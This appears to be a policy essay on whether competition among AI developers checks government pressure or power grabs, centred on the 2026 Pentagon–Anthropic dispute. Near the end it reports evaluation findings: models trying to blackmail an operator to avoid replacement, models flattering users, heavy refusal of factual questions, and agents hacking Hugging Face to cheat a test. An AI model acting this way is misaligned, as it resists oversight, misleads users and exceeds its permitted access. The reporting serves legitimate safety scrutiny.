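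Livermore opened with 123 employees. Its first designs, tested in 1953 and 1954, produced such small explosions that observers called them fizzles. The Commission kept funding the laboratory, where an ARPA manager might have dropped it. By September 1954 Livermore had well over a thousand employees and a budget of $14 million, double the previous year's. Sybil Francis's thesis, *Warhead politics*, attributes the two laboratories' different strategies partly to congressional support for competition and an informal rule against duplicating each other's work.

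The rivalry did improve technical judgement. The two laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War, and the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) credits these with large reductions in the size and weight of warheads. The rivalry was intense, and Bartman's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory* (2023) quotes a Livermore scientist's joke from the late 1980s: "The Soviets are the competition, but Los Alamos is the enemy." The laboratories still write their simulation codes separately so they can compare results, although they share a supercomputer.

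Los Alamos and Livermore also caught each other's mistakes. In the best-known case, Livermore proposed an X-ray laser, powered by a nuclear explosion, to destroy Soviet missiles, and Los Alamos showed that it was infeasible. A rival's review isn't always right, though. At the end of the Cold War, Livermore advised against building the W88, a Los Alamos warhead for submarine missiles, on safety grounds that turned out to be wrong, according to Washington Monthly.

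The X-ray laser also shows the limits of this check. Roy Woodruff, who directed weapons development at Livermore, thought that Teller and a colleague had misled senior officials about the laser's prospects. He drafted letters to President Reagan's science adviser and to an arms negotiator to correct the record. Congress's auditors found in GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) that he didn't send them because Livermore's director asked him not to. They also found that the laboratory's managers, including Woodruff, had made similarly optimistic statements. Woodruff later said the laboratory had forced him out of his post and reduced him to entry-level status. Energy Secretary John Herrington, whose department funded both laboratories, told weapons scientists to stop disagreeing in public. "I think all this needs to be fought out inside the lab," he said, according to the Los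 Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*.

The arrangement gave neither laboratory a check on the government's use of the weapons. The laboratories designed warheads, and presidents decided how many to build and whether to fire them. The rivals did resist a president in 1978, but on the same side, when the leaders of both opposed the five-year ban on nuclear tests that Jimmy Carter was seeking. FAS's *F.A.S. Public Interest Report*, published that June by a scientists' group that wanted the ban, describes Livermore as having felt obliged to tell the Joint Chiefs that it would resist a ban they were ready to accept. Norris Bradbury, who had retired from running Los Alamos in 1970, favoured the ban. The negotiations failed for several reasons, including worsening relations with Moscow. Organisations that resist their funder may do so to protect their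 own programme, and competition between them doesn't help much when they all have the same programme to protect.

The president could also have ended the rivalry. In February 1995 an advisory panel proposed moving Livermore's weapons design work to Los Alamos, as Physics Today reported. Clinton kept both laboratories that September. One reason was the Defense Department, which the Energy Secretary said "was not comfortable" without a review function independent of Los Alamos, according to the American Institute of Physics. The Pentagon wanted an independent check on the warheads because it had to rely on them, but no customer of that kind would ask for an independent check on the president.

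### The university grants of 2025

Research universities more closely resemble independent performers. They have their own trustees, staff and income, and compete for federal grants from many agencies. In 2025 the Trump administration cut or froze grants to several universities, citing antisemitism on campus and other complaints, and demanded changes to their governance.

| University | Federal money cut or frozen | Response | Terms or result |
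|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia | About $400 million | Settled, July 2025 | Paid $221 million and accepted an outside monitor |
| Brown | About $510 million | Settled, July 2025 | Promised $50 million to workforce programmes in Rhode Island |
| Cornell | More than $250 million | Settled, November 2025 | $30 million to the government and $30 million for agricultural research |
| Northwestern | About $790 million | Settled, November 2025 | $75 million to the government |
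| Harvard | More than $2.2 billion | Sued, April 2025 | Won in September 2025; the government appealed |
| UCLA | About $584 million | University of California researchers sued | A judge ordered most of it restored by late September 2025 |

Harvard had the most money at stake but also the largest endowment, about $53 billion. Even so, it spent the summer of 2025 in settlement talks while its case was before the court, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Research Funding Cuts Are Illegal, Judge Rules*. Elsewhere, people other than the leaders who settled could also object. At UCLA, researchers won without the university joining them. At Columbia, a judge dismissed a suit by professors' unions, ruling that they had no standing to recover grants that belonged to the university. If an AI developer's directors give in to the government, its engineers may or may not be able to continue the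 challenge.

Federal agencies froze Harvard's grants within hours of the university refusing a list of demands about its governance and teaching, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2025). Judge Allison Burroughs found that the government had retaliated against protected speech and that its stated concern about antisemitism was a pretext. It had also skipped the notice, attempts at voluntary compliance and hearings that civil rights law requires before an agency cuts off funds. The American Council on Education, which backed Harvard on appeal, says she also found unconstitutional conditions and coercion.

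The unconstitutional conditions doctrine bars the government from requiring people to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, even one it had no duty to offer. In *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), a Texas junior college had declined to renew the one-year contract of a teacher who publicly criticised its governing board. The Supreme Court held that he could sue, although he had no right to a new contract. In 1996 it extended similar protection to government contractors, in the case of a Kansas rubbish haulier who had criticised his county's commissioners. In principle, then, a developer that loses government funding for criticising the government can sue, even if the government simply declined to renew its contract.

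The government may still decide what it wants to buy. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Court let it bar federally funded family-planning projects from counselling patients about abortion, partly because the staff remained free to do so elsewhere. But in 2013 the Court struck down a rule that required groups fighting AIDS abroad to declare their opposition to prostitution to receive federal money, because the rule restricted their speech outside the funded work. By this reasoning, the Navy could require a model built for it to pass its tests, but it couldn't require the developer to stop criticising the president. Demands about how the developer's commercial models behave are harder to classify.

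A performer also has to prove why it lost the money. Harvard could point to written demands and to a funding freeze that came almost immediately after it refused them. A programme manager who cites a missed milestone leaves much less evidence, so the doctrine probably protects best against officials who are careless or open about their motives.

The government's main argument on appeal was that the dispute was about contracts and belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. "There's no First Amendment right to money," the Justice Department's lawyer told the appeals court in October 2026, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026). The Court of Federal Claims can award money for a broken contract, but it generally can't order an agency to resume a grant, and it doesn't hear claims that rest on the First Amendment alone.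 The Crimson described the three judges as sceptical. But the argument is serious, because the Supreme Court relied on much the same reasoning in August 2025 when it voted five to four to let the National Institutes of Health (NIH) keep withholding cancelled grants.

Harvard waited almost five months for its first ruling, and the appeal hearing came nearly 18 months after the freeze. Meanwhile, the government moved to revoke Harvard's certification to host foreign students, which the courts blocked, and opened a new visa investigation in October 2026, according to Harvard Magazine's *Judge Vacates Trump Administration Limit on International Student Visas*. It also sued over admissions records and over the treatment of Jewish and Israeli students, and judges dismissed both cases, as The New Republic's *Harvard Wins Against Trump’s Extreme Lawsuit Over Admissions Data* reports. Harvard kept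 winning, but it had to keep going to court. AI developers also employ many foreign researchers, so a government could try to pressure them through visas too.

### Ways to make performers more independent

Funding developers through several agencies helps if the faction is inside one agency, since a developer that loses its Energy Department money might keep its Defense Department money. It does very little against a president. Harvard's grants came from many agencies, but those agencies all answered to the president.

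Congress can do more, because it can write limits into spending laws. In 2025 the NIH tried to cap what it pays universities for overheads at 15 percent of a grant's direct costs. A federal appeals court ruled the cap unlawful in January 2026, relying partly on wording that Congress had put into every annual health spending law since 2018 (Venable, *First Circuit Holds NIH Rate Caps Unlawful*, 2026). The protection lasts only while Congress keeps renewing the wording, and a president may still not spend the money. In September 2025 the Supreme Court allowed Trump to withhold about $4 billion in foreign aid that Congress had approved. Congress could also name the developers it wants to fund, but it would then be making a choice that ARPA leaves to people who understand the research.

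States have sometimes funded research that the federal government wouldn't. After President George W. Bush restricted federal money for embryonic stem cell research, California's voters approved $3 billion in bonds for the field in 2004. A state could support safety testing or a modest public laboratory in the same way. But $3 billion over a decade wouldn't keep a developer at the frontier, where companies now spend more than that in a few months. Allied governments have more money, but the US government might treat a foreign funder as a security risk and could refuse the export licences that joint work would need.

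Outside revenue gives a developer the most freedom to turn down federal money, and the main US developers already have it. It also makes a developer answer to customers, who may want it to stay on good terms with the government.

Limits on the government's power to cancel funding would help developers that have no other income. In 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that a standard termination clause doesn't let agencies cancel grants merely because their priorities have changed. In November she refused to suspend the ruling during the appeal and criticized the government for deliberately slowing the case (Manganis, 2026, *Mass. Judge Nixes Feds' Bid To Stay Grant Termination Ruling*). The appeals court also declined to suspend it in December (Ferrarin, 2026, *1st Circ. Won't Halt Mass. Ruling Foiling Grant Terminations*).

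Strict limits on cancellation would undermine an ARPA-style programme, which has to be able to drop failing projects. A contract could allow this while still protecting performers by requiring an outside technical panel to confirm that a performer has missed its milestone, and by guaranteeing several months of funding after any cancellation. In Harvard's case, five months of funding would have lasted just about until the first ruling.

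## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Unlike Harvard, Anthropic earned most of its money from private customers when it clashed with the federal government in early 2026. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude AI models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that operate without human control. In response, the government told federal agencies to stop using Claude and military contractors to stop dealing with the company. Rivals were ready to supply the Pentagon instead, and two courts disagreed about whether the government had broken the law.

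### From contract talks to a ban

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026). The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it made awards to Anthropic and three other developers.

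Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always ruled out the two uses later in dispute. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its AI platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them and kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so Anthropic's competitors would face the same demand.

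Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued his case in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research and engineering. He said that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for weapons decisions in which a mistake could kill people, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For instance, an agency can lawfully buy a great deal of personal data from commercial brokers but has too few analysts to study it all, a limit that AI could remove. As models improve, the objection about reliability should weaken and the one about surveillance should get stronger. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

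The Pentagon's spokesman said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's restrictions on these uses would have had little practical effect on the Pentagon. But officials also objected to a supplier setting any limits beyond the law.

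Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

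Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

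Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, four days after announcing it. The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and on 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### What the ban threatened

The Treasury, the State Department, NASA and other agencies immediately started cutting off access. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, far more than its Pentagon contract was worth.

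Hegseth's order to contractors was the most dangerous part of the dispute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell to the military and also rent Anthropic the computers it runs on. Taken literally, the order would have made them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. A faction able to enforce an order like that could shut down a developer through its suppliers.

Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March, 27 days after the posts. Her injunction left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by lawful means. The government later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban all commercial activity with Anthropic, but Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could still quietly enforce the ban by not giving new contracts to companies that ignored it.

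Officials soon wanted to work with Anthropic again. In April the company announced that it would deploy Mythos, a new model with strong hacking abilities, to help defend important software. It briefed several agencies, and Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. According to news reports, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model. Anthropic probably had some leverage that a weaker developer wouldn't have had, because it had one of the best models in a field the government cared about.

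### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws that use similar names for the same danger but are worded differently. Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in separate courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on defence purchasing | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
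| What that source might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Warning to the supplier | The statute requires notice to Congress | The supplier gets notice and a chance to respond, which an urgent threat can delay |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
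| Result | Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August | Judges ruled for the government, 2–1, on 25 September |

Lin held that the older law was aimed at hidden sabotage, and that a company that openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary. She also found the evidence weak. The government's rationale rested entirely on a four-page memo that Michael wrote three days after the announcement. Undisputed evidence contradicted his warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic delivers a finished model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. After that, the company can't alter the model, switch it off or see what users ask it. The government stopped relying on Michael's warning and argued instead that it could no longer trust Anthropic.

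Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Anthropic had kept the same two restrictions throughout its time as a military supplier, and officials had praised its work. Nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until the disagreement reached the press. The government also said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter its models even if the company signed the contract, which makes it harder to believe that the refusal to sign caused the ban. Lin found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand, but she rejected the company's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

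Under the earlier case of the Kansas rubbish haulier, judges can weigh a contractor's right to criticise the government against the government's needs as a customer. Lin thought this balancing didn't apply because the government had gone far beyond choosing what to buy, but she added that Anthropic would have won under that test as well.

The appeals court had already been less sympathetic. In April it declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case, weighing what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference in military supply during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the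 May hearing.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit's September ruling, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Rao that the Pentagon had ample support for excluding Claude. His argument depended on the word "manipulate". He reasoned that Anthropic deliberately manipulates how its models work by training them to refuse certain tasks. The 2018 law covers "any person", and Katsas did not think "manipulate" implied bad motives. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), he wrote that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant.

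Katsas relied on two incidents. In one, Claude refused requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In the other, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over using Claude in an overseas operation, which press reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The majority thought officials could reasonably worry that a vital defence system might "fail to engage". Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

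Both incidents look weaker in Lin's account. The disease researchers had been using the commercial model rather than the government version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dispute over the operation began when an Anthropic executive, talking with a software vendor, questioned Claude's use. Nobody at Anthropic tried to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that he had no objection.

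The rulings can both be right about what the two statutes mean. They are harder to reconcile on why the government acted, because Lin found retaliation for speech and Katsas found an ordinary contract disagreement. Part of the difference may come from what each court was reviewing. Katsas's explanation is plausible for the exclusion from Pentagon systems, since a customer might well want to drop a supplier that rejects a term it considers essential. It doesn't explain a presidential order to agencies that have nothing to do with defence, or a ban on all dealings with military contractors.

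Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that because "otherwise manipulate" comes after sabotage and malicious tampering in the statute, it should cover only similarly hostile or deceptive acts. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that, under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor will have to "agree to the Secretary's demands" or risk designation as a national security threat. According to the National Law Review, that reading could let the government call a company that rents out software a supply chain risk because the company can cut off a customer for not paying, and so might deny access.

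The reading is especially broad for AI because all the main developers train their models to refuse some requests. The Pentagon could use the same reasoning against any of them, so a law like this can put pressure on every developer at once, however many there are.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, mainly arguing that Hegseth announced his decision first and produced the reasons afterwards, as described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government filed its opposition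 on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance, as Foretek (2026) reported for Law360.

The full court had not acted by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. The court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's exclusion remains in force, so contractors may not use Claude to perform their Pentagon work. According to the National Law Review, it is unclear whether this covers, for example, an accounting tool that runs on Claude. Some contractors may drop Anthropic entirely to be safe.

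### What the replacements agreed to

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to run other companies' AI on its classified networks. Reports put the number of companies at seven or eight. The companies included OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceX, along with firms that mainly supply chips or cloud computing, such as Nvidia and Amazon.

OpenAI had published part of its contract soon after the February deal. The company said it shared Anthropic's two red lines and had a third, against automating high-stakes decisions about people. But the contract allowed all lawful purposes. It barred the models replacing Claude from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control. The Pentagon can change its own policy, although OpenAI said the contract held the department to the rules in force at signing. After criticism, OpenAI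 added a clause in early March against intentionally using its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data.

These limits matter because the department could breach the contract by ignoring them. But officials, not OpenAI, would usually decide first whether a use complied. In an angry message to his staff, Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, dismissed OpenAI's technical safeguards as "safety theater". OpenAI said that it would run its models through its own cloud service, keep control of its safety systems and involve employees with security clearances. If it does so in practice, OpenAI has more technical control over its models than Anthropic had over the copies it delivered. By the appeals court's reasoning, that control could also make OpenAI a supply chain risk.

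Press reports in April described a weaker arrangement at Google. Its contract reportedly stated that its AI was not intended for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It also stated that Google had no right to veto lawful decisions about military operations. A statement of intended use records what the parties expect but gives the company little it can enforce.

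The replacements kept some wording on the same subjects but gave up most of the power to decide what it meant. Hegseth's January order made this likely. It required everyone to accept the clause, so a company that refused would be competing for military work against companies that had accepted it.

### How much one refusal can achieve

A president who wants to misuse AI may need only one developer to agree. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer would refuse an improper demand half the time, independently of the others. Four developers would all refuse only one time in 16, or about 6 percent of the time, so a single project with the same principles would be a better barrier. The single project might not have the same principles, since it would work much more closely with the president, but it would be a worse barrier only if it refused less than about 6 percent of the time.

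In practice, developers' refusals wouldn't be independent of one another. The government punished Anthropic publicly, and other companies could see the consequences. The 17 former officials warned that developers would avoid setting safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation. But employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Such employees might make their own companies more willing to refuse next time, although both companies signed agreements anyway.

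Anthropic's refusal also applied mainly to future models. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on models already in government systems. If a faction had taken over the Pentagon in February 2026, it could have used those copies for surveillance without Anthropic knowing. A developer that runs its models on its own computers can cut off a customer, but officials would then have more reason to fear losing the system during a war.

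The existence of rivals thus did little to stop the government from getting what it wanted. But Anthropic survived its refusal with its models, staff and computing power outside government control, and it could keep arguing in public. Its lawsuits also put the demands, the emails and the Pentagon's reasoning on the record. If a single national project had objected in the same way, its director might have lost his job before anyone outside heard about it.

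Anthropic survived largely because it had other sources of income, and its valuation reportedly rose above $900 billion after the ban. But private customers would have been much less help if Amazon, Google and Microsoft had obeyed Hegseth's original order. The courts removed that threat within a month, partly because the government could find no law to support the order. The result would have been very different if the developer had relied on one dominant customer, or if the government had been willing to ignore a judge.

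### The case against a private veto

Anthropic's opponents had a serious argument about democracy. Voters elect the president and Congress, not Amodei. If elected officials decide that a military operation is lawful and necessary, it is hard to see why a company's terms of service should override that decision. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed a brief for the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But he argues that a supplier the military depends on should not keep control over lawful uses of its product, because commanders can't plan around a tool whose maker may object.

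Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Still, if Michael's account is right, an officer under attack might have had to wait for a company executive to approve a use of AI, which few people would want, whatever they think of Hegseth.

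The technical worry is also reasonable in general, since an insider at any developer might build a secret loyalty into a model. But the Pentagon had no evidence that Anthropic had done this, and it conceded in court that Claude posed no more of this risk than any other opaque AI model. The worry is therefore a reason to test every supplier's models thoroughly rather than to single out the one that stated its limits openly.

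The existence of rivals weakens the argument about a veto, because Anthropic could withhold its own product but couldn't stop the Pentagon from buying another. Competition makes a company's refusal less effective and therefore less dangerous.

Anthropic's limits aren't democratic, because the company chose them, had already relaxed others for the military, and could relax these if its leaders or investors wanted to. Congress could settle both issues by writing its own limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Every supplier and the Pentagon would then have to follow the same rules, and a developer that refused to break them would have the law on its side.

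## What rivalry among US developers has and has not constrained

Until Congress writes such rules, competition has to provide some of the limits they would impose. Rivals could constrain what a developer charges, what it keeps secret, how it handles safety, and how much power its leaders gain over the company and the government. Judging the effect of rivalry requires guessing what a lone developer would have done, which is fairly safe for prices but much less so for the rest.

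### Prices

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it charged $30 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $60 per million output tokens. In August 2025 it charged $1.25 and $10 for GPT-5, a much better model. Anthropic cut the price of Opus, then its strongest line, by two-thirds in November 2025.

Some of this would have happened without competition, because chips and models became more efficient. A lone seller would have passed on less of the saving, though. In the simplest textbook case, where demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a monopolist does best by charging

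p = (a + c) / 2

Here c is the cost of serving one more unit and a is the price at which nobody would buy. If a is $100 and c falls from $20 to $4, a monopolist cuts its price only from $60 to $52, while competing sellers with the same costs would cut theirs from about $20 to about $4. AI developers charge more than that minimum because they have to recover the cost of training and because customers will pay extra for quality. Anthropic kept Opus at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for more than a year and a half while rivals were cutting prices. Still, rivalry has very probably kept prices down, though nobody can say by how much.

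Low prices matter for capture because they give a captor's possible opponents access to good AI, but only to the systems that developers choose to sell.

### Technical secrecy

Competition gives developers a reason to hide their methods. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and computing power, citing both safety and the "competitive landscape". Anthropic had similar reasons for redacting METR's study of its research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A single national project would have no American competitors to hide its methods from, but it would probably classify its work to protect it from spies, so the public might learn even less.

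Rivals also make secrets harder to keep. California, where most of the developers are, voids nearly all agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Companies can still sue over stolen secrets, but they have to prove the theft. xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of inducing xAI engineer Xuechen Li to steal trade secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit because xAI had not shown that OpenAI did so, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

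The clearest push towards openness came from a Chinese company, DeepSeek. After it published the weights of a strong reasoning model in January 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models. That August OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since 2019. Rivalry among US developers has probably done little to inform the public, but it has spread knowledge of how to build frontier models across several companies. A single project would have kept that knowledge among its own staff.

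### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

OpenAI's founders created it because they feared a monopoly on advanced AI. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if somebody was going to develop it anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and several others founded OpenAI as a non-profit that December, and Musk gave it $38 million in its early years.

The fear of one person controlling AI soon returned inside the company. In 2017 the founders discussed creating a for-profit arm to raise money, and Musk wanted control of it. His fellow founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to him that "absolute control is extremely important to you". They noted his fear that Google's AI chief might create a dictatorship, and said they shouldn't build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. In the same message they asked Altman why he cared so much about being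 chief executive. Musk left in 2018 and started xAI in 2023.

Elon Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in February 2024, alleging that they had "stolen a charity" by shifting to a structure with a for-profit arm. He also sued Microsoft, alleging that it had helped them through its investments. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, unwind the restructuring and make OpenAI pay its non-profit arm more than $130 billion, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026).

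The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had known about the for-profit plan since at least 2017 and had registered a company through his family office to serve as a for-profit version of OpenAI (Tom's Hardware, *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). Two law professors testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit company (CBS News, *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). The nine-person advisory jury took about 90 minutes to decide that Musk had sued too late. California allows three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict at once, so nobody ruled on whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity. Musk said he would appeal, but she suggested an appeal would be hard because the jury had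 decided a question of fact.

Musk, a rival, had both the money and the motive to press this case. It made public hundreds of pages of private emails, texts and meeting notes, and Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that wants stronger non-profit control of OpenAI, found this encouraging but noted that outsiders still don't know the details of when and why the committee made these requests. State attorneys general supervise charities, so they could have sued if Musk had not. Those of California and Delaware obtained conditions from OpenAI before it restructured in 2025, but they didn't make its founders testify in court.

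Musk was still a poor guardian of the public interest. Winning the suit would have crippled OpenAI, a competitor of his company xAI, and OpenAI's lawyer called the suit an attempt at sabotage. Gold and Delouya also report texts in which Musk and Zuckerberg discussed buying OpenAI together. If they had bought it, the heads of two rival developers would have controlled a third.

### The 2023 board crisis

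On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board used its power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire him, Greg Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

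Without another employer to go to, staff could still have resigned, but they would have given up their pay and the computers they needed for their research. Microsoft could offer both, so the board could not assume they were bluffing. The board was also weakened because it explained itself badly and because employees were expecting to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, which would probably have collapsed without Altman. Microsoft was also as much a patron as a rival, since it already had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology. Rivalry therefore explains part of the board's defeat, and perhaps not the largest part.

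Sutskever, then an OpenAI director, said in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit that the board had also discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival, while Altman was out. The merger did not happen, but the crisis over control of OpenAI could have left the country with one fewer independent developer.

The ability to leave strengthens whoever the staff want to follow. In 2023 it helped OpenAI's chief executive prevail over the board, which had the authority to check him. It can also work against a company's leaders. A group of researchers left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, and Jan Leike, who had led some of OpenAI's safety work, joined them in 2024 after complaining publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products. Someone plotting to seize power would lose staff to competitors if the staff distrusted them, but a popular plotter might keep the staff or take them along.

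### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Each gave the other API access and relaxed some of the outer safeguards that would have blocked the tests. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They published the results on 27 August.

Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI's reasoning models, behaved as well as or better than its own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help a simulated user with drug synthesis, biological weapons or terrorist attacks. Every model except o3 flattered users to some degree, and models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional operator who was about to replace them. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at resisting attempts to extract their hidden instructions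 but were easier than o3 to trick into breaking their rules. The Claude models also declined to answer up to 70 percent of questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

Each company published something unflattering about itself, since its rival's criticism would have come out anyway. This comes close to the check that having many developers is meant to provide, because few outsiders had comparable tools and neither company depended on the other for work. But each tested only what the other had agreed to supply, and GPT-5 came out before the results did. Neither claimed an exact like-for-like comparison, and nobody was looking for a loyalty that a skilled team had tried to conceal.

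The goodwill was also limited. In the same weeks, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's engineers had broken Anthropic's terms by using its coding tool. Anthropic promised to keep allowing access for safety tests.

### The promise to let evaluators in

OpenAI was already using outside testers before 2026 and described its approach in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025), but it kept a good deal of control. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published (METR, 2026).

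In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Altman pledged the same for OpenAI that day.

Anthropic moved first, naming Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as an evaluator on 18 September. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture was an odd choice for an independent evaluator because it already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which evaluators argued that nobody with significant other business with a developer should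 assess that developer. Anthropic announced a stronger arrangement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI named four evaluators on 16 November.

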